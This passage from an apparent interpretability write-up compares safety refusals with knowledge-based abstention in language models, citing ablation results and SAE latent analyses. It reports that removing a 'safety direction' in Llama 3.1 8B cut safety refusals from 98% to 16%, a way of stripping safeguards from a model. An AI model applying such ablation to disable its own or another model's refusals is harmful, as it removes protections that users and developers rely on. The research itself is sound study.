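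### What happens when a researcher removes the safety direction

When Aaliyan removed the safety direction in Llama 3.1 8B, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%. Abstention for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. This is the best evidence that this abstention doesn't depend on the main direction for safety refusal.

In the opposite test, removing the direction for lack of knowledge had only a weak effect, even though a probe could perfectly identify the questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer. The direction may reflect missing knowledge without having much influence on the reply. If so, its low cosine similarity with the safety direction is weak evidence about whether the two kinds of declining share a later step.

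Joad and colleagues also found that after they removed a safety direction, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, or asked for something a language model can't do. But the size of such effects depends heavily on the test. On a common pool of requests that the models normally declined, removing a direction derived from one set of unsafe requests stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, even though most of the pool concerned safety or content policy.

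They also used an SAE to look for shared parts and found about 880 latents that ranked among the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds of request. They describe these as a common core, with other latents specific to particular reasons or styles. But an SAE activates few latents on any one token, so many of the 1,000 may barely distinguish declined requests from answered ones. Using the same pool of harmless prompts for all eleven kinds would also increase the overlap.

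The automatic labels for these latents varied with the data. One latent received a label about harmful public messages when the researchers combined all the datasets, and a label about unsupported file types or media when they used requests beyond the model's abilities. The latent could respond to something both kinds of request share, or the labels could be unreliable.

Lim and colleagues found that weakening abstention can also weaken safety refusals, so developers may not be able to change one without affecting the other, despite the evidence that the two kinds of declining differ.
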